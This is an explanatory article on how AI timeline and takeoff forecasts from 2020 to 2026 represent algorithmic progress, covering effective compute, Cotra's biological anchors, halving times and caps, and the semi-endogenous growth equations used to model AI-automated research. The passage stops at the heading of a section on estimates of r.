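# How AI timeline and takeoff models represent algorithmic progress, 2020 to 2026

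## What a forecast has to assume about algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress, or software progress, is improvement in methods and data that lets the same amount of computation produce a more capable AI system. Examples include a better network architecture, a cleaner dataset, and a better split of computation between model size and training data.

Many quantitative forecasts of advanced AI are based on computation. The forecaster picks a capability, estimates how much computation it would take to train a system that has it, and works out when a developer could have that much. Computation is easy to count, and AI systems have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more of it. But algorithms keep improving, so a given capability takes less computation to train each year, and the forecaster needs a number or an equation for how fast that amount falls.

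Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" set the pattern for later forecasts. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, and when a project could afford it. A transformative model is one with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. The answer to the second question depends on algorithmic progress, the falling price of computation, and developers' growing willingness to spend. Because Cotra held the requirement fixed at 2020 methods, the report treats any later improvement in methods as extra computation.

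### Effective compute

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the hardware performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Software efficiency, S, is how many units of computation at a reference date one unit is worth now, so S is 1 at the reference date. Effective compute is the product:

effective compute = physical compute × S

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in the reference year. Two years later, when S has reached 9, it trains a successor with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The successor's effective compute is 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 36 times the first model's, although its training used only four times as much computation. The developer could also now rebuild the first model with a ninth of the original computation.

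Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* (2023) defines the same quantity, effective FLOP, as the physical FLOP that a given level of performance would have required if algorithms had not improved.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) expresses the effective compute of the largest training run as software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent, where the last two factors together give physical compute. Because the three factors are multiplied, their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year.

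Software gains take effect faster than gains in the other two. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, applies a software improvement to all installed chips, while a better chip design improves only chips bought later. Kokotajlo and Lifland give much the same reason in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) for focusing on software when they ask how suddenly AI could improve.

Davidson's framework assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020. Someone who thinks that no amount would have been enough will reject the framework, whatever rate of progress it uses. Any claim that one FLOP is "worth" ten older ones also depends on how capability is measured. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made this point in a 2026 update to its own model, and added that treating training compute as one number that determines capability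 "seems increasingly fraught". A single figure for training also leaves out the gains developers can get by letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

### Converting between units

Authors quote the rate of software progress in three ways. The halving time, T, is the time in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls by half; it equals the doubling time of S. The yearly multiplier, g, is the factor by which S grows in a year. The third unit is OOM per year. With T in months:

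g = 2^(12/T)

OOM per year = log₁₀ g = 3.61/T

Algorithmic progress of 3x a year is equivalent to a halving time of about 7.6 months, 1.3x a year to a halving time of about 32 months, and a 16-month halving time to about 1.7x a year.

| Halving time (months) | Yearly multiplier | OOM per year | Growth of S in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.3x | 0.11 | 14x |
| 24 | 1.4x | 0.15 | 32x |
| 16 | 1.7x | 0.23 | 180x |
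| 12 | 2x | 0.30 | 1,000x |
| 9 | 2.5x | 0.40 | 10,000x |
| 7.6 | 3x | 0.48 | 59,000x |
| 6 | 4x | 0.60 | 1 million x |
| 5.2 | 5x | 0.70 | 10 million x |

The last column shows why seemingly small disagreements about the halving time matter. *GATE* cites three studies that together put it at 9 to 16 months. Over a decade, the algorithmic gains implied by the two ends of that range differ by a factor of nearly 60. If physical compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, it would take about three and a half years to make up the difference.

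### Four choices

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the target capability needs 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) more effective compute than today's largest training run, and that physical compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year. With no software progress, the target is 12 years away.

The starting rate affects the forecast date because it compounds every year until the target is reached. At 1.3x a year the wait is just under ten years, and at 3x it is just over six. The rate is seldom a direct measurement. Epoch AI's 2023 model multiplied the historical rate in computer vision by a factor, taken from an internal poll, for how far that rate should carry over to transformative models. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* combines several estimates, one of them from a very small sample, into a rate of about 4x a year "with substantial uncertainty".

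A cap is the highest S that the model allows. It can delay the target date, because once software reaches the cap, all further progress has to come from hardware and spending. If software improves 3x a year and the cap is 100, software stops improving after about four years and the target arrives in year eight instead of year six. At 1.3x a year, the same cap makes no difference, because S is only about 13 when the target arrives. *GATE* gives a reasonable argument for having a cap: many standard algorithms already run as fast, asymptotically, as theory permits, so software progress as a whole probably has a limit too. That argument doesn't establish how high the limit is, and Epoch AI's 2023 model again relied on an internal poll to set it.

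How software progress responds to research input affects the forecast date because the people, money, AI labour and computation that go into research will not keep growing as they have. Suppose AI systems start to help with research after three years, and software progress in OOM per year doubles, from 3x to 9x a year. The wait then shrinks to about five years. If good ideas get harder to find instead, and progress in OOM per year halves at the same point, the wait grows to a little over seven years.

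Scale dependence means that an algorithmic improvement saves a larger share of computation in large training runs than in small ones. It changes the forecast date because a hardware slowdown would then slow software progress too. Suppose that half of the 3x a year, measured in OOMs, came from runs getting bigger, and that growth in physical compute now drops to 0.25 OOM a year. A forecaster who treats software progress as independent of scale would expect a wait of about eight years, while one who allows for the dependence would expect nearly ten. Such dependence is plausible, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports total gains of about 8x at small scale and far larger ones when extrapolated to 2023 training budgets. *GATE* lists not capturing such differences as one of its limitations.

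### Three families of model

In the simplest models, algorithmic progress depends only on time. In both Cotra's report and Epoch AI's 2023 model, S grows at a set rate until it nears a limit. A tenfold rise in research spending would not change the path of S, nor would an AI system that could do the research itself. The advantage is that each input is a historical trend that readers can check. However, Epoch AI warns that such extrapolative models can overstate the chance of especially long timelines.

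Other models treat algorithmic progress as the result of research. They use a growth equation, borrowed from economics, that links research effort to the growth of S. This creates a loop in which better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI takes over some of the research, and the research speeds up. Davidson's model, *GATE* and the AI Futures Model have this structure. So do the models in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The research input differs between models. *GATE* uses money, while METR's model combines human labour with computation.

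The loop seems to be the main thing that fixed-rate models miss, but modeling it takes a lot of parameters, many of them guesses. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's model, counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and cut them to 8 in his own, partly because complex models can be more sensitive to their assumptions and harder to understand.

A third approach extrapolates capability directly and leaves algorithmic progress implicit. The best-known example uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) use this approach in one of the two methods in *Timelines Forecast*, extending METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the level they think a superhuman coder needs. The trend has no separate term for S, and its slope combines the effects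 of better algorithms, more chips and more spending.

That avoids a hard measurement, but forecasters still need an assumption about algorithmic progress if they want to change one ingredient and hold the others fixed. To estimate how much AI help would speed up the whole trend, they have to say how much of the trend was algorithmic, and Lifland and Jurkovic use a figure of half of all AI progress in 2024. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also had to separate the ingredients, because it forecasts the effect of slower growth in computation. It ties time horizon to effective compute and infers algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year.

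Some models don't fit into one family. Kokotajlo and Lifland model progress as driven by research, but they measure the progress still needed in years of human-only research instead of FLOP. They then shorten those years with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software progresses with AI help than with human researchers alone. The AI Futures Model originally used the time-horizon trend to set its computation requirement and a research equation to work out when developers would meet it.

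### Timelines and takeoff

A timelines forecast predicts when AI will reach some level, while a takeoff forecast predicts how long it will take to get from a stated early level of AI automation to a much higher one. Two forecasters can agree on the date of human-level AI and still disagree about whether takeoff will last months or decades.

The arithmetic is similar in both cases. Davidson describes takeoff time as roughly distance divided by average speed, where the distance is the gap in effective compute between the two levels and the speed is how fast effective compute grows while AI crosses it. A forecast of a date not far off depends heavily on today's rate of software progress. During takeoff, AI does a growing share of the research, so the forecast depends less on today's rate and more on the response to research input and the cap. If human-level AI is only a few OOM away, the gap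 that takeoff has to cross cannot be larger than that, so in Davidson's framework a short timeline tends to imply a fast takeoff.

Takeoff durations from different models are hard to compare because they have different start and end points. Davidson measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them, and calls the 20% fairly arbitrary. Kokotajlo and Lifland start at a superhuman coder, which does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer faster and more cheaply, and end at superintelligence, which may lie well beyond Davidson's end point. Kwa offers METR's model for timelines only, because it does not treat research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run and what to conclude from them) as a separate ability. Superhuman taste could make takeoff faster than the model predicts.

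### The models, 2020 to 2026

- 2020: Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report. The year in which a developer could afford to train a transformative model.
- June 2023: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. The time from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks, and the date of human-level AI.
- 2023: Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. The probability of transformative AI by each year.
- March 2025: *GATE*, from Epoch AI. The path of automation, investment and economic growth under assumptions that the user can change. Epoch AI offers the outputs as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions.
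- April 2025: *Timelines Forecast*, by Lifland and Jurkovic with the forecasting group FutureSearch, published with the scenario AI 2027. The date of the first superhuman coder.
- April 2025: *Takeoff Forecast*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, also part of AI 2027. The time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence.
- August 2025: Davidson and Houlden's model, from the research organisation Forethought. How far and how fast software would improve once AI automates AI research.
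- December 2025, with updates in 2026: the AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project. The date of an Automated Coder, an AI that the leading AI company would give up its human software engineers to keep, and the time from there to superintelligence.
- February 2026: Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model, from METR. The date at which AI automates 99% of AI research and development.

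## 2020: Biological anchors and fixed halving times

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model by comparing the training with the processes that produced the human brain. There is no single obvious way to count the computation that "trained" a brain, so Cotra used six, which she called anchors.

Two of the anchors are direct counts of computation. The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared. As Epoch AI explains, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any one time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

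The other four anchors start from the speed of the brain, about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra guessed that a transformative model with a 2020-style architecture would need ten times that, and then multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the 10¹⁶ FLOP that the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds of behaviour it takes to tell whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. N is the number of data points of that length, which rises with the number of parameters in the model. The three neural network anchors differ in H, which ranges from one second to about 17 minutes for the short-horizon anchor, from about 17 minutes to about 12 days for the medium-horizon anchor, and from about 12 days to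 about 32 years for the long-horizon anchor. The genome anchor also has a horizon of years, but it sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome.

Cotra put 65% of the weight on the three neural network anchors, including 30% on the medium-horizon one, and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were too low. Epoch AI later reused the anchors in *GATE*.

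### A halving time and a cap for each anchor

Cotra then let each anchor's requirement fall with its own fixed halving time until it reached its own floor. The floor is equivalent to a cap on software efficiency, S.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Yearly multiplier | Cap on S | Years until S reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 3.5 | 1.22x | 100 | 23 |
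| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 3 | 1.26x | 100 | 20 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 3 | 1.26x | 1,000 | 30 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 | 1.41x | 1,000 | 20 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2 | 1.41x | 10,000 | 27 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 | 1.41x | 100,000 | 33 |

The requirements, halving times and caps are Cotra's, all of them approximate. The yearly multipliers and the last column follow by arithmetic, if S grows steadily until it hits the cap. (For the short-horizon anchor, Cotra also gave an end point of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2100, which is 1.5 OOM below the start and not quite the full 2.)

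The anchors with the lowest requirements have the slowest progress and the lowest caps. Cotra's report, as quoted in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), reasons that a low requirement leaves less room for improvement and should make further progress harder. If 10²⁸ FLOP would have been enough in 2020, that year's algorithms were already not much less efficient than a child's brain. A requirement of 10⁴¹ FLOP would mean they were about as wasteful as natural selection, so researchers should have plenty of improvements left to find.

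That seems right, but it gives only a direction and doesn't determine whether the lifetime anchor's cap should be 100 or 10,000. The caps also resolve little of the disagreement between anchors, which are 13 orders of magnitude apart in 2020 and still 10 apart once every cap has been reached.

### Where the halving times came from

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020). They measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that classifies photographs in the ImageNet dataset. They retrained later open-source models, stopped each one when it reached AlexNet's accuracy, and counted the FLOP. By 2019 the best model, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, which implies a halving time of about 16 months. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* puts the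 cost improvement from Moore's law over the same period at 11x.

Hernandez and Brown's measurement is clean but narrow. Cotra describes the trend as a fit to six data points, while Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* counts 15 retrained models; presumably the six are the ones that set a new low for training compute. Epoch AI also objects that the halving time is sensitive to the exact benchmark and performance threshold. Hernandez and Brown found faster progress for some language and game-playing systems.

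Cotra had two other pieces of evidence. The first was that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of mixed integer programs (a kind of optimization problem) on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. The second was Katja Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. Cotra chose not to examine it in detail because it mostly predates the deep learning boom and its results were hard to convert into halving times. Instead, she relied on a summary from Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, who thought the six domains were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

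So the evidence pointed to somewhere between one and three years, with the only neural network figure near the fast end. Cotra's halving times run from 2 to 3.5 years, which is 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as the ImageNet figure. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reprints, she gives these reasons for going slower:

- Image classification and integer programming are narrow problems with simple benchmarks, and large groups of researchers could optimize for those benchmarks directly.
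- Nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody can optimize directly for making one cheaper. Any savings have to come from work on proxies, such as a better architecture for language models that happens to carry over.
- A transformative model may need several partly independent abilities, such as vision, language and motor control. Halving its total cost could then take progress on all of them.

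These are plausible reasons for some adjustment, but they don't determine its size, and Cotra gave no formula for it. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would want to adjust in the opposite direction. Hadshar tried to reconstruct the adjustment and got a factor of about 1.7.

There is also an argument for assuming faster progress. Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, cites later research in which measured progress varied by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the easy savings, while frontier AI had much more room for improvement. If that is right, Cotra adjusted her estimate in the wrong direction.

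Cotra wrote that, of the model's four main components, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

### One anchor worked through

The medium-horizon anchor is a useful example because it had a large share of the weight and sits near the middle of the range. Cotra's forecast starts in 2025, when she expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion. At about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about 7.9 OOM more.

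Three trends close the gap:

- The requirement halves every 2 years until it has fallen by 3 OOM.
- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- Spending doubles every 2 years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. After that it grows with GDP, at 3% a year.

The figures below simplify Cotra's calculation by treating both limits as hard stops, setting GDP at $24 trillion in 2025, and leaving out software progress before 2025.

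| Start of year | Requirement (FLOP) | Spending on the largest run | Largest affordable run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3 × 10³⁴ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2035 | 9 × 10³² | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 2 × 10³² | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | 3 × 10³¹ (at the cap) | $430 billion | 4 × 10³¹ |

The two lines cross in 2044, about six months before software reaches its cap. By then, software has closed 2.9 orders of magnitude of the gap, spending 2.6, and cheaper hardware 2.3. Software is the largest single contributor, at 37%, but spending and hardware together account for 63%.

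The cap on software progress delays the date for the long-horizon anchor but not for the short-horizon anchor. On the short-horizon anchor, a developer could afford the training run in 2036, when software has improved only about 15-fold, below the cap of 100. On the long-horizon anchor, software reaches the cap in 2051, when the training run is still 1.5 OOM beyond what a developer could afford. Better hardware and slow growth in spending close that gap in 2062. Without the cap, the date would be 2056.

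The cap also limits how much a better estimate of the rate could have changed the forecast. If Cotra had used the unadjusted 16-month ImageNet figure for the medium-horizon anchor, software would reach its cap in 2038, and the date would move from early 2044 to late 2043. A halving time of six months would give the same late-2043 date, because hardware and spending would still have to supply the other 4.9 OOM. A faster rate would not change the long-horizon date. Moving the medium-horizon date by more than a few months requires a higher cap as well as a faster rate. With no cap, the 16-month figure gives 2040.

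A common explanation for why Cotra's forecast now looks too late is that it underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten gives this as the main reason, citing a later rerun of Davidson's model with measured rates. That may be right for Davidson's model, but Cotra's model caps total algorithmic progress, so correcting the rate would have changed her forecast much less.

Cotra combined all the anchors and put the probability of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). She rounded the median to 2050.

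### Objections to the progress forecast

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the conclusions of Cotra's long and complicated report depended mainly on one or two inputs, above all the assumption that Moore's law would continue. The algorithmic forecast, which came up almost as an aside, relied on one paper about image classifiers and was the component Cotra had studied least. Cotra admitted this, and nostalgebraist wished more people would make such admissions, but complained that she had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model.

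Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, and that working out what follows from it is still useful. But he concedes the point about algorithmic progress. That concession seems only partly right to me, given the caps, but the caps have been studied no more than the rate has, since none of Cotra's three sources measured an upper limit.

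In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn objected that Cotra had entered the halving times for algorithms and computing prices as single fixed numbers. He thought they should be probability distributions that change over time, and that using fixed numbers made the forecast overconfident. He also thought the algorithmic halving times were too long, and used 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of 2 to 3.5. His best-guess version of the model gave a median date of about 2036.

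Algorithmic progress accounts for only part of that 16-year shift. Hobbhahn also cut the computation that a model needs relative to the brain by 1.5 orders of magnitude and moved weight away from the genome and evolution anchors, though he assumed slightly slower hardware progress. His version still used fixed halving times, and he adjusted afterwards, by judgment, for the uncertainty this left out.

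Cotra published conservative and aggressive forecasts alongside the best guess, which partly answers the charge of overconfidence. But readers can't easily tell which input matters most by comparing three complete sets of inputs. Astral Codex Ten suggests that distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial term and given more probability to very early dates.

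Some evidence on the rate came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About 30 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, predicted how much further the compute needed to match AlexNet would fall. Hadshar converts their median answers into a halving time of 1.6 years for 2024 to 2030. The superforecasters were much more conservative than Cotra on hardware and spending, but they predicted faster algorithmic progress. The comparison is weak because their question was about ImageNet, the kind of narrow task on which Cotra also expected faster progress. When Hadshar lengthened their halving time by a factor of 1.7, the model's output did not change significantly.

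Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in a December 2021 essay. He expected AI to change through new paradigms, which a steady rate of improvement on 2020 methods could not represent. He also thought that if existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

Alexander's 2022 post includes a reply to this kind of objection. The reply is that a new method is just a more efficient way to do something that was already possible with enough computation, so it counts as algorithmic progress, which Cotra had already included.

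Cotra's model could by definition count a new paradigm as algorithmic progress, but its cap on that progress is a problem. On Alexander's reading, Yudkowsky expected new paradigms to move AI training from something like evolution towards something like a human childhood. The compute estimates for those two in Cotra's table are 13 orders of magnitude apart, and her most generous cap on algorithmic progress is 5 orders of magnitude. Her halving times describe what she called incremental progress. She treated breakthroughs, which could make an impossibly expensive model affordable, as a separate possibility.

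Cotra also accepted part of Yudkowsky's conclusion. According to Epoch AI, she thought the model understated the probability of transformative AI on long timescales, because by then researchers would probably have found alternatives to scaling up 2020 methods. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten found no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky had described, but judged that he was basically right to expect AI sooner than 2050.

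### Cotra's 2022 update

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Much of the change was unrelated to algorithms. She had come to think that AI able to automate most AI research would be transformative enough, a lower bar than automating science in general. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Hadshar attributes this to newer chips being better, large companies paying less than the rental price Cotra had used, and developers getting more out of their hardware. The correction had the same effect as nearly seven years of software progress at a two-year halving time.

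Cotra changed her mind about how to forecast algorithmic progress. She now described the 2020 projections for software, hardware and spending as simple trendlines that she hadn't thought about very much. She thought a better model would tie the rate of progress to research investment, which would probably grow faster than in the past if AI products made money. She also thought AI systems might take over parts of AI research before they were transformative.

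Cotra did not use this to produce new halving times, and Hobbhahn wrote after the update that his disagreements still applied to it. She credited the researcher Carl Shulman with raising the point about investment and Tom Davidson with the research to develop it.

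## The growth equation that links research effort to software efficiency

Cotra wrote in 2022 that a better model would tie software progress to research investment. Economists had by then been using an equation of that kind for almost three decades. It comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, which attributes long-run economic growth to people finding new ideas.

Any number of people can use an idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) gives the example of a spreadsheet program. Somebody writes the code once, and a million workers can then use it. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for new ones.

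In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of productivity was proportional to the number of researchers, so a country that doubled its research workforce would permanently grow twice as fast. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the historical record of industrialised countries contradicts this kind of prediction, and modified Romer's model to fit that record.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A 2017 version of the paper reported that research effort across the whole US economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, had fallen 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the increase in researchers, since growth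 itself fell by less than half.

The growth equation has a separate exponent for each of two effects. When more people work at the same time, they may duplicate one another's work, and the remaining ideas may be harder to find than earlier ones.

### The equation

For software, it reads:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

The growth rate is the proportional increase in software efficiency, S, at a given moment. (In these units, 3x a year is a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.)

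- I is research input, which could be researchers, money, AI labour, experiment compute or a mix.
- λ is the parallel-effort exponent. Doubling research input multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, so at λ = 1 progress is twice as fast, and at λ = 0.4 it is only 1.3 times as fast.
- φ is the difficulty exponent. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate that the same research input produces by 2^(−φ). At φ = 0.32, that is a cut of about a fifth. A negative φ would mean that past discoveries make new ones easier.
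- θ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) point out in *Estimating Idea Production* that several older models are special cases of this equation. When φ = 0 and λ = 1, the equation is Romer's. When both exponents are zero, S grows at a constant rate regardless of research spending, as Cotra assumed it would until software reached its cap.

Authors use different letters for the same quantities:

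| Quantity | Symbol | Jones | Erdil and colleagues | *GATE* | Davidson and Houlden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency, or stock of ideas | S | A | A | S | S |
| Research input | I | R | I | I_S^RD | R |
| Parallel-effort exponent | λ | λ | λ | λ_S | λ |
| Difficulty exponent | φ | β | β | φ_S | β |
| Constant | θ | none | θ | θ_S | a |
| Returns to software research | r = λ/φ | λ/β | r = λ/β | λ_S/φ_S | λ/β |

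The symbol φ can be confusing because Jones sometimes writes the equation for the absolute increase in ideas instead of the growth rate. In that version, φ is one minus the difficulty exponent, so a φ of −2 there is equivalent to a φ of 3 here. The symbol r can also mislead, because the r that Davidson and Houlden report is λ/β multiplied by a further factor for the role of labour in research.

### Long-run growth

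For software to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant. As S rises, the term S^(−φ) shrinks at φ times the growth rate of S. Meanwhile I^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of I. The two cancel when:

φ × growth rate of S = λ × growth rate of I

growth rate of S = (λ/φ) × growth rate of I = r × growth rate of I

The steady rate is also stable. If software grows faster than this rate, problems get harder more quickly than extra research can make up for, and growth slows. If software grows more slowly, extra research more than makes up for the rising difficulty, and growth speeds up.

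On this path, each doubling of research input brings r doublings of S. If r is 1 and research input grows 3x a year, software efficiency also grows 3x a year. If growth in research input then drops to 1.5x a year, growth in software efficiency eventually does too. Under this equation, a forecaster who extrapolates software progress at a fixed rate is assuming that research input will keep growing at its old pace.

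Neither the constant θ nor a one-off increase in research input affects the long-run growth rate. If a developer doubles its research input and then keeps growing it at the old rate, progress first speeds up by a factor of 2^λ. The speedup then fades, leaving S at 2^r times the level it would otherwise have reached. In Romer's model, the faster growth would be permanent.

### When AI does the research

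Suppose AI systems take over all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research work, so I rises in proportion to S. Substituting S for I, and absorbing the proportion into the constant, gives:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(λ − φ)

If λ is larger than φ, the exponent is positive and growth accelerates as software improves; if λ is smaller, growth slows. Since r = λ/φ, the threshold is r = 1. Each doubling takes 2^(φ − λ) times as long as the one before.

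With λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.32, r is 1.25 and the ratio is 2^(−0.08), or 0.946, so each doubling takes about 5% less time than the last. With φ = 0.5, r is 0.8 and the ratio is 2^0.1, or 1.072, so each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. In the last column below, the first doubling is assumed to take three months.

| λ | φ | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000x) |
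|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 5% shorter | 24 months |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | same length | 30 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 42 months |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 13% shorter | 17 months |

Crossing the threshold matters less over a few orders of magnitude of improvement than the word "explosion" might suggest. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.25 cuts the time for a thousandfold improvement by less than half. The first and last rows have the same r but different speeds because the pace depends on the difference between λ and φ as well as their ratio.

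On one side of the threshold, in the first row, the doubling times shrink so steadily that their sum is about 4.6 years, at which point S would be infinite. This is a sign that the equation needs a limit. On the other side, in the third row, software keeps improving indefinitely, but ever more slowly. The feedback still helps there, because each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, compared with 41% if the research input were fixed and φ were the same.

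The value of r determines whether progress keeps accelerating once AI has taken over research. The size of the initial jump depends instead on λ and on how much AI increases research input. If AI multiplied research input by 100 overnight, progress would speed up about sixfold at λ = 0.4 and a hundredfold at λ = 1.

The threshold of 1 also applies only when better software feeds back into software research alone. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers a whole economy in which AI can replace workers and output pays for more machines. Growth in that economy is faster than exponential if r plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1. The paper uses an r of about 0.32 for US productivity, so a capital exponent above about 0.68 is enough.

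*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that also covers partial automation. It multiplies r by two further elasticities, that of research effort with respect to AI capability and that of capability with respect to software efficiency. (An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in another.) Progress accelerates if the product of all three exceeds 1. Letting I rise in proportion to S assumes that the two extra elasticities multiply to 1.

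### Labour and experiment compute

Researchers need computation to test their ideas. If AI labour becomes abundant while the supply of chips stays fixed, research input may grow much more slowly than labour. A standard way to represent this is a constant-elasticity function:

I = [α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is cognitive labour, whether human or AI, and E is experiment compute. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of labour. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. This ease is usually reported as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

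Suppose α is 0.5, labour and experiment compute both start at 1, and labour then rises a thousandfold while experiment compute stays the same.

- If the two are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), research input rises about 500-fold.
- If σ is 1, the function becomes L^α × E^(1 − α), and research input rises about 32-fold.
- If σ is 0.5, the two are poor substitutes, and research input only doubles. A million times as much labour would still not take it above 2.

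At λ = 0.4, these increases would make software progress about 12, 4 and 1.3 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1. More labour then always raises research input, but a 1% increase in labour raises it by only about α%. With experiment compute fixed, the threshold becomes α × r = 1. If α is 0.5 and r is 1.25, the product is 0.625, so AI-driven progress slows down. Davidson and Houlden report this product, λα/φ in the notation used here, as their r.

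With σ below 1, the share of a labour increase that passes through to research input keeps falling as labour grows. Progress may accelerate at first, but the shortage of compute eventually stops research input from growing, and rising difficulty then slows software progress. With σ above 1, the share rises towards 1, so the full r eventually applies.

Whether labour can replace experiment compute is therefore at least as important as the value of r. The one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues report, by Whitfill and Wu, was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that anyone knows the right function for combining labour and compute. They suggest measuring how much more research gets done when AI capability rises, which doesn't require specifying that function.

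### Slowing growth near a cap

The equation has no upper limit on S, so modelers add one. *GATE* multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance to the cap, measured in orders of magnitude, that software has yet to cover. With S starting at 1, the factor is:

(log cap − log S) / log cap

If the cap is 10,000, software grows at half the speed it otherwise would once S reaches 100, and at a quarter once S reaches 1,000.

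Davidson and Houlden reduce r by the same amount at every doubling so that it reaches zero at the cap. Acceleration ends once software has completed a fraction 1 − 1/r of the doublings to the cap, where r is the starting value. That fraction is a fifth if r starts at 1.25 and half if it starts at 2. They note that this rule is very specific and could be too aggressive or too conservative.

The choice of rule can determine whether progress accelerates at all. One example assumes λ = 0.4, φ = 0.32, AI doing all the research, ample experiment compute and a cap of 1,000. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule, progress then accelerates over the first two doublings. Under *GATE*'s rule, it slows from the start because approaching the cap reduces growth by more than the feedback adds. With those exponents, progress would accelerate under *GATE*'s rule only if the cap were above about 270,000. There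 are no data on software near its limits with which to choose between the two rules, so an r slightly above 1 is weak grounds for predicting acceleration.

### Estimates of r

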